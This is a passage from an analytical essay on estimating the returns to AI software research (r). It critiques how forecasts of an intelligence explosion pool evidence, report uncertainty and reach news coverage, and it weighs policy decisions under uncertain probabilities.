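This ranking depends on the ranges that Tadepalli chose. The number of staff across the whole AI sector grows by only 0.21 log points a year, compared with 0.64 at the bottom of his range for research effort. If the range started at 0.21, with equal ratios still equally likely, the logarithm of effort growth would have a standard deviation of 0.49, compared with 0.40 for efficiency growth. Research effort would then be the larger source of uncertainty about the efficiency return. Better data on efficiency would still be valuable, but they would resolve less than 45% of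 the uncertainty if there is also serious doubt about what counts as research effort.

### How the forecast combines four sources

The range for efficiency growth comes from four estimates, and they disagree far more than the range suggests.

| Source | Growth of efficiency, log points a year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running language models | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Pretraining of language models | 0.99 | 1/6 |
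| Training of image-recognition systems | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Training improvements that help equally at every scale | 0.09 | 1/6 |

Tadepalli uses the weighted average, 0.92, as the median of a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.40 on the log scale. That standard deviation is the weighted average of the sources' errors. The last source has no published error, so he uses the one for pretraining. The resulting 95% range is 0.42 to 2.02.

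The estimate of 0.09 lies outside this range, almost six standard deviations below the median. The distribution gives a value that low a chance of a few in a billion, even though it comes from one of the four sources and has a weight of one sixth. This happens because the method averages the errors within each source and ignores the disagreement between them, so the distribution would be just as wide if the four sources agreed perfectly.

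A mixture keeps the disagreement among the four sources. For each draw, the analyst picks one source at random according to its weight, then draws a growth rate from that source's distribution. The next table compares the two methods for the efficiency return, with the range for research effort unchanged. The mixture figures are approximate.

| | Single pooled distribution | Mixture of the four sources |
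|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| 95% interval | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.07 to 3.1 |
| Share below 0.5 | 4% | 19% |
| Share above 1 | 56% | 57% |
| Share above 1.4 | 27% | 34% |

The mixture puts 57% of draws above one, close to the original share, but this similarity makes the original result look more robust than it is. The efficiency return is practically never above one if the low estimate is right, but exceeds one in about 69% of draws if one of the other three is right. The estimates therefore disagree about whether acceleration is fairly likely or out of the question. The mixture also puts nearly a fifth of the draws below 0.5, where progress would slow down quickly, and more draws above 1.4, where it would speed up sharply.

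The low estimate comes from the retraining experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues. It counts only improvements that work equally well in small and large training runs, which added up to a factor of about 2.6 between 2012 and 2023. Gains of this kind are available on a fixed stock of computers, so this measure is arguably the most relevant of the four, despite the gaps in the experiments, and can't simply be dismissed as an outlier. A weight of one sixth is a reasonable compromise, but a forecast should show what it implies.

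The result also depends on how the growth rates are averaged. Tadepalli averages the four rates directly, but his distribution is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so averaging their logarithms with the same weights would be just as natural. That would give a growth rate of 0.71 instead of 0.92. The central efficiency return would then be 0.83, and only about 34% of draws would exceed one. He objects that combining the distributions on a logarithmic scale would give more weight to sources with small errors, and the low estimate has no published error of its own. A plain average of the logarithms with fixed weights avoids that problem. The low estimate lowers this average much more than it lowers the direct one, because 0.09 is a tenth of the other values.

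### Is the loop strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues don't simulate the future. They ask whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain itself, with AI doing only as much research as it does now. Their measure of AI capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The loop then has three links, and acceleration sustains itself if their product is above one:

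r × (rise in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of log efficiency) > 1

They set r to 1, their rough calibration, and the last link to 6.5, so doubling software efficiency adds 6.5 × log 2 = 4.5 points to the index. They get the 6.5 from how the index rises with training compute, assuming that better software has the same effect as more compute. The middle link must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index has to raise research effort by at least about 15%.

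They estimate the actual rise at about 9%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey that Anthropic reported in its documentation for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, its engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is 9% per point, so the product is

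1 × (log 4 / 16) × 6.5 = 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

A loop of this strength still amplifies progress. Suppose a company hires enough people to raise its research effort by 10%. The resulting software improvements add another 5.6%, the improvements that follow add 3.2%, and so on. The total approaches 10% / (1 − 0.56) = 23%, more than twice the original increase. But without new people or computers, the gains get smaller with each round.

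#### What could change the verdict

If efficiency and research effort both triple each year, r is 1. If efficiency instead grows tenfold, as Ho guesses in a figure that Cunningham and colleagues also cite, r is log 10 / log 3 = 2.1. The table shows the product for both values of r and three estimates of how much AI had raised research effort over the 16 points. The two lower estimates are the ends of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey.

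| Rise in research effort over 16 points | Efficiency triples each year (r = 1) | Efficiency grows tenfold each year (r = 2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

With tenfold growth and a fourfold rise in effort, the product exceeds one, which reverses the conclusion. But tenfold growth doesn't fit well with a last link of 6.5. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and training compute grew 4.5-fold, that link would imply a gain of about 25 index points a year, while Anthropic's models took more than a year to gain 16. Matching the observed gain would require a last link of about 4.2 or less, which brings the product back down to about 0.76. If efficiency tripled instead, the implied gain would be 17 points a year, much closer to the observed one. This check assumes that Anthropic's training compute grew about as fast as the industry's.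 If it grew more slowly, software could account for more of the gain. Even so, the tenfold figure alone is not a good reason to think the loop has passed the threshold.

The 9% is the most uncertain number in the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold increase is very likely an overestimate, since it depends on engineers judging their own productivity. The increase also applies only to human labour, which is one part of research effort. If labour has a weight of one third and computing makes up the rest, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort only about 1.6 times, and the product falls from 0.56 to 0.19. The loop would then have to become more than five times as strong to sustain itself.

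But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Suppose AI contributed almost nothing during the first eight points and the entire fourfold gain came during the last eight. Each recent point would then have raised research effort by about 19%, which is above the threshold, and the product would be 1.13. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to be rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

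Another way to estimate the middle link, without surveys, is to multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems by the value of one extra index point compared with running more AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues put that value at 0.15 to 0.3, based on an older study of trade-offs between training and running models. To reach the threshold of 0.15 when r is 1, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers. If the value is only 0.15, it would have to spend all of it. No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low compared with spending on people and experiments.

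A METR experiment also suggests that spending more on AI agents to do research soon stops helping. Agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task where each 1% gain takes human contributors roughly $2,500 of labour. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The experiment covered one task, and the agents' progress curve comes from one run, so the result is a weak guide to what better systems will do.

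The product also applies only to the present. If AI speeds up some parts of model development but not others, the loop can pass the threshold for a while and then fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. For example, AI might quickly improve the low-level code that runs on computer chips, because it can test each change automatically. But if that code already runs at half the maximum possible speed, its speed can double only once more.

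#### The data that companies could publish

AI companies have most of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues list the information that would help and think companies could share much of it without giving away secrets.

| Link in the loop | Data requested |
|---|---|
| r | Training compute of models released since 2024; research staff by seniority and role; yearly spending on experiments, on running AI for research and on training data; total research spending, with an index of input prices |
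| Rise in research effort per index point | Randomised trials of how much a more capable model helps researchers; results of AI systems working alone on real training problems; the share of technical advances that AI produced |
| Index points per unit of efficiency | Software efficiency measured in both small and large training runs |

They consider three gaps the most important: how fast software efficiency is growing inside the companies, how research spending is split among people, data, experiments and running AI, and how much AI contributes to actual discoveries. The spending shares would be among the easiest to release, because companies already have them in their accounts. Measuring AI's contribution is harder. A count of lines of code or hours saved doesn't show how much faster the software improved, so a company would have to compare teams that use different models on similar research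 problems.

Data from AI companies on training compute would be especially useful for determining whether efficiency grows threefold or tenfold, because outside researchers have to guess how much compute recent models used.

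## How to report an estimate that straddles one

Someone who has to act on an estimate of r needs more than the number and a remark that its interval contains one. An analyst who writes for such a reader should do seven things:

1. Name the measures of efficiency and research effort and the years they cover. It also matters which inputs count as effort. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues measured effort in dollars, which pay for both researchers and equipment. Their own r refers to labour alone and is therefore lower.
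2. Give the estimate, its interval and the interval's level. An estimate of 1.27 with a standard error of 0.15 has a 90% interval of 1.02 to 1.52 and a 95% interval of 0.98 to 1.56, so the choice of level can decide whether the interval contains one.
3. Give the probability that r is above one and the prior behind it. If the data are weak, give the probability for several priors.
4. Name the model in which one is the threshold. If experiments need so much computing that the threshold is three, the probability that r exceeds one is of little use.
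5. Describe the next few doublings of efficiency at a low, a middle and a high value of r.
6. List the errors that the interval doesn't cover.
7. State what new evidence would change the estimate and, if possible, by how much.

For the chess program Stockfish, this takes one paragraph:

Public records of Stockfish's playing strength and of the tests its developers ran give an r of 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 1.12). The probability that r is above one is about 12% with a flat prior, and between 8% and 20% with three other priors. One is the threshold for accelerating progress only if AI systems do all the research, doubling their efficiency doubles their research effort, and they have enough computers for experiments. If AI research met these conditions, had the same returns as chess programming and needed six months for its first doubling of efficiency, the first five doublings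 would take 2.8 years. They would take 4.3 years if r were 0.53 and 2.4 years if it were 1.12. The interval doesn't cover errors in converting playing strength to computing time, the possibility that progress led to more testing, or differences between chess and AI. Allowing for a plausible conversion error raises the probability that r is above one to about 23%. Data from a period when testing changed for reasons unrelated to progress would give a better estimate.

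(The times assume a λ of 0.39, the estimate for chess.)

### Three faulty summaries

An estimate of r that isn't significantly above one doesn't rule out an explosion. If it did, the chess estimate would also rule out a slowdown, because it isn't significantly below one either. Relying on significance would also mean ignoring some alarming results. If the standard error is 0.5, an estimate of 1.9 is not significantly above one. But if r were 1.9 and λ were 1, progress would be about 27 times as fast after ten doublings.

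A median estimate of r above one does not by itself justify predicting an explosion. For linear programming, the median is 1.08, and the probability that r is above one is only slightly more than half. Even if r were exactly 1.08 and all the conditions of the simplest model held, progress would be only 1.7 times as fast after ten doublings.

An interval that contains one doesn't make the two sides equally likely, as the 12% for chess shows, so calling the question a coin flip is misleading. Unlike the odds on a fair coin, these odds can also change with new data. Someone who knows that a coin is fair will still give even odds after watching a hundred tosses, but an analyst who gives even odds on whether r exceeds one because she has no data should revise them when she gets some. With a normal prior centred on one, the chess data lower her probability from 50% to 13%.

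### How published reports word it

Epoch AI's 2024 article comes closest to this procedure among the published reports. It gives the chess data, the estimate and the standard error, and explains the model behind the threshold. It also warns that the model overstates the case for a software singularity if experiments need a lot of computing. Its plot of the other four fields marks r = 1 with a dashed line, and the caption says that the line "does not always have qualitative significance".

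The article doesn't give a probability that r for chess exceeds one, or describe what would happen at different values. It calls the estimate "just shy" of the threshold, but in the simplest model with a λ of 1, ten doublings take about twice as long at an r of 0.83 as at 1. A reader who sees only the "weak evidence" against acceleration from chess quoted, or only the "very plausible" returns above one across all the cases, will also get the wrong impression.

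In Google DeepMind's safety paper, which draws on the same research, Shah and colleagues write that the evidence is not conclusive, that returns high enough for runaway growth remain plausible, and that "we should be prepared for this eventuality". That recommendation depends both on the estimate of r and on a judgement that being unprepared would be much worse than preparing, so a reader who disagrees with the judgement could reject the recommendation without disputing any of the numbers.

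Shah and colleagues also cite surveys in which Grace and co-authors asked AI researchers how likely technological progress is to become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming human workers at every task. Shah and colleagues see some support for rapid acceleration in the answers but call them "by no means definitive". Such surveys don't depend on any measurement of r, though many respondents have probably heard the same theoretical arguments.

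In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli warns that 49% of draws is not a probability. He points out that the data are too noisy to give a precise probability, even for someone who takes the model literally, and that they describe past rather than current AI development. In his conclusion, though, he refers to "the likelihood of being in an SIE, 49% of draws" (an SIE is a software intelligence explosion). Many people will read "likelihood" as "probability" and miss the earlier warning. It would be safer to write "49% of draws, over ranges I chose" wherever the number appears.

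Tadepalli also reports the simulation's 95% interval alongside a capability return of 3.45, which comes from the central inputs. It would be better to report the interval with the simulation's median of 2.01, because 3.45 makes the typical draw look much further above the threshold than it is.

An estimate of r can be explained in ordinary words, so that readers can see how close it is to the threshold without knowing what r is. At an r of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of two needed to sustain the next doubling.

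### The September 2026 paper and its coverage

The paper by Chan, Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and others reached far more people than any earlier work on r. In the main text, Chan and colleagues report "central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9" for three fields of AI research and add that uncertainty is substantial. That range is the spread of the three central estimates, but a hurried reader could take it for an uncertainty interval that lies entirely above one. The 90% credible intervals, given in an endnote, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three contain one.

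The paper's most quoted figure is that a year's worth of progress could eventually take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues state next to it that this assumes AI does all the research, r stays at the estimated level, and no other bottleneck appears. They don't show how the result varies with r, so the next table repeats their calculation for other values of r, keeping their λ of 1.40 and first doubling time of 4.5 months.

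| r | Where the value comes from | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | bottom of one 90% interval | never |
| 1.07 | bottom of the highest 90% interval | 5.6 years |
| 1.2 | lowest central estimate | 2.3 years |
| 1.39 | value in the paper | 1.4 years |
| 1.9 | highest central estimate | 11 months |
| 3.21 | top of the highest 90% interval | 8 months |

Such a table would have fit in the paper's supplement and shown policymakers that the date is much less certain than "about 1.5 years" suggests.

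Shortening a paper can also remove caveats. Chan and colleagues write that the evidence is "preliminary and sometimes mixed" but suggests the feedback loop could overcome obstacles such as diminishing returns. The matching sentence in their summary on the GovAI website keeps "preliminary" but omits "sometimes mixed".

In the paper, Chan and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion is uncertain but that governments should prepare for one anyway. News outlets gave these two points different weight. In the Axios article *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) writes that, according to the paper, AI models that automate their own improvement "will create" an explosion. Chan and colleagues write only that this could happen. Olson corrects the impression later in the article, reporting that they consider an explosion far from certain and listing limited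 computing power, diminishing returns and long training runs among the possible obstacles. The article doesn't mention r or its intervals.

Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close* for The Next Web, also led with the warning but kept the paper's "could". Dong (董), in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, put the five-week figure in the headline with a "may". Dong's article gives the central estimates of r and explains that the calculation assumes full automation and that future returns will be similar.

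In Romania, HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* relayed a Guardian report and opened with the call for governments to prepare. The Greek article, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), describes an intelligence explosion as an uncertain possibility but cites Axios, rather than the paper, for the reasons. If Axios had cut a caveat, InfoCom's readers would probably not have seen it. An author who wants a caveat to survive secondhand reporting should put it in the same sentence as the figure that journalists will quote.

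### Does formal presentation hide weak evidence?

When Davidson and Houlden published their forecast of how fast and how far a software intelligence explosion might go, one reader objected that it was more formal than its evidence justified. The critic focused on the distance to the limits of software, and saw no reason why better data should make learning at most 300 times as efficient, rather than three thousand or three million times. Another weak point was that part of the initial speed-up relied on a survey of five researchers. The critic worried that casual readers would see a long paper with equations and a simulation and assume the results had solid evidence behind them.

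The authors replied that the model takes only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it approaches each input from several angles. They thought dropping the simulation would have made the forecast worse and less transparent, because explicit ranges let others see what follows from the assumptions and substitute their own. They had also rounded the results heavily and warned in the summary that the inputs were very uncertain. An earlier draft had more warnings, but reviewers found them excessive.

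Even so, the authors accepted part of the criticism. They agreed that the distance to the limits could reasonably have a much wider range, removed the word "exactly" from a description of what the paper forecasts, and promised a note at the top saying that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence the results.

The objection is much stronger against some results than others. The finding that at least three years of progress would probably fit into one depends little on the guessed distance to the limits, but the finding for ten years depends on it heavily. A reader can't tell from the rounded figures of 60% and 20% that the 20% is more speculative.

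It would help to mark each input as measured, adjusted or guessed, and to show next to each result how much it changes when the guessed inputs change. A simulation makes both easier. Without one, a reader would have to trust an expert's overall impression, which could depend on the same guesses without the reader knowing. General disclaimers don't solve this problem, because they apply equally to every number.

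### Research on communicating uncertainty

Experts sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear losing the public's trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using five experiments with 5,780 participants in total, including a replication with a national sample and a field experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read a statistic about a topic such as unemployment, immigration or global warming. Some saw only the number, some also saw a range, and others read in words that the number was uncertain.

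People who were told about uncertainty saw the numbers as less certain, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of that decline came from verbal statements of uncertainty. Numerical ranges reduced trust very little, so an analyst has no good reason to hide the interval for r in an endnote.

These results apply less well to uncertainty about the model. A range for unemployment mainly reflects the limits of a well-understood survey. The interval for r depends on a disputed formula and leaves out some of the largest errors, and the experiments don't show whether people would notice these problems. People might trust the interval more than it deserves because it looks like the familiar ranges in official statistics. The experiments also measured trust rather than the quality of decisions.

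Readers can also misunderstand words for probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, assigns each term a range, such as at least 90% for "very likely" and at most 33% for "unlikely". Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked people in 24 countries what probabilities such statements conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but came closer to the official meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the term.

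The same problem probably affects estimates of r, because it comes from how people understand the words. Terms such as "very plausible" are, if anything, worse than the IPCC's, since they have no official definition. One person may read "very plausible" as 40% and another as 80%. "Unlikely" would suit the 12% for chess, but it should appear with the number. People's tendency to interpret these terms as closer to 50% also suggests that some will make the coin-flip mistake of reading "uncertain" as "even odds".

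The IPCC also has a separate scale for confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts. An analyst could use it to describe model uncertainty, reporting medium confidence that r for chess is unlikely to exceed one (about 12%) and low confidence that this result applies to AI research. The analyst then states doubts about the model explicitly instead of making up an adjustment to the 12% to account for them.

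### Bars, curves and tables

An interval bar is the simplest way to display an estimate of r, but it can look very different depending on the scale. Tadepalli's interval for the efficiency return runs from 0.45 to 2.52. On an ordinary axis, 73% of the bar lies above one, which makes acceleration look likely. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios, only 54% does. The actual share of draws above one is 56%, so the logarithmic axis is much less misleading here. A bar also doesn't show that values near the middle are more probable than values near the ends.

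A density curve shows where the probability is concentrated. Epoch AI used violin plots, a version of this, for its four Bayesian estimates. Readers can see roughly how much of each shape lies above r = 1, but most people would struggle to tell 55% from 65% by eye. The shape also depends on the prior, which readers can't see unless the analyst plots it too. Plotting the prior would be worthwhile when an estimate is based on a single growth rate and a wide prior, because it shows how much the data changed the distribution.

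Neither picture shows what a value of r would mean for the speed of progress. A table can show outcomes alongside their probabilities, as the next one does for chess. It uses a flat prior and a λ of 0.39, and assumes that AI research meets the conditions of the simplest model.

| Value of r | Probability | Speed of progress after ten doublings, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 20% | less than 0.3 times |
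| 0.7 to 1 | 68% | 0.3 to 1 times |
| 1 to 1.2 | 12% | 1 to 1.6 times |
| Above 1.2 | less than 1% | more than 1.6 times |

Although r may be above one, the table shows that a large acceleration would be very surprising if AI research had the same returns as chess programming. The table is the best of the three formats for someone who has to make a decision, but it needs more assumptions than a bar. For instance, raising λ to 1 would increase the 1.6 in the last column to 3.2. An analyst should therefore state the assumptions directly above or below the table, and add a bar or curve for readers who want to check the estimate.

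### Decisions with unequal costs

Whether to prepare for an explosion doesn't depend on whether it is more likely than not. People insure their houses against fire although most houses never burn down. Suppose a government can spend $200 million on measures like those that Chan and colleagues propose, such as auditors inside AI companies, emergency plans and war games. If AI progress accelerates sharply, these preparations avoid $10 billion in damage. If it doesn't, they achieve nothing. With p as the probability of acceleration, preparing is worthwhile if

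p × $10 billion > $0.2 billion, or p > 2%

At a probability of 12%, the expected benefit is $1.2 billion, six times the cost. The three other priors for chess lead to the same decision. The government only needs to know that p is well above 2%.

Now suppose the government is considering a temporary halt to some AI research, which would cost $5 billion and avoid the same damage. The halt is worthwhile only if p is above 50%, and none of the chess probabilities is that high. The weaker estimate of 1.07 gives probabilities of 27%, 54% or 79% under different priors, so the decision would depend on the opinion of whoever chose the prior.

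Better information can be worth more than the halt. If p is 12% and a study could reveal in time whether acceleration was coming, the government would order the halt only when needed and gain $5 billion in 12% of cases. The study would therefore be worth up to $600 million. This is a good argument for requiring companies to report the data that would improve estimates of r.

There is also a serious case against acting on such numbers, because the 12% is the probability that r for chess exceeds one, not the probability of a dangerous acceleration in AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI does all AI research within the planning period and a 30% chance that a shortage of computers for experiments doesn't prevent acceleration. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 1.8%, just below the 2% needed to justify even the cheap preparations. The 50% and 30% are invented, as would be any figures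 that an advocate of preparation used instead.

The damage estimate is no more reliable. If it is ten times too high, preparation is justified only if the probability is above 20%, rather than 2%. If someone instead includes human extinction and counts it as almost unlimited damage, even a tiny probability seems to justify any measure. The argument then no longer helps to choose between policies, because one person can use it to demand a halt and another to demand that a careful company race ahead of its careless rivals.

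Intervention also has risks that a simple calculation leaves out. Chan and colleagues mention the harm from delaying progress and the danger that a government could use its powers to slow every company except one it favours. These harms can occur whether or not r is above one, and they are largest for the most drastic measures.

But preparation can help even if r is below one, because auditors and emergency plans would also be useful during a temporary burst of fast progress. The 1.8% leaves out these cases, so it underestimates how often preparation would help.

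The uncertainty is a stronger argument against expensive, irreversible measures than against cheap ones. Waiting for a precise estimate is also risky, because Chan and colleagues expect an explosion to move faster than normal policymaking. They recommend preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence emerges. For example, a government could pass a law now that requires outside approval for new training runs only once auditors find that software progress has been five times its current speed for three months. If progress never became that fast, the law would cost little more than the measurements.
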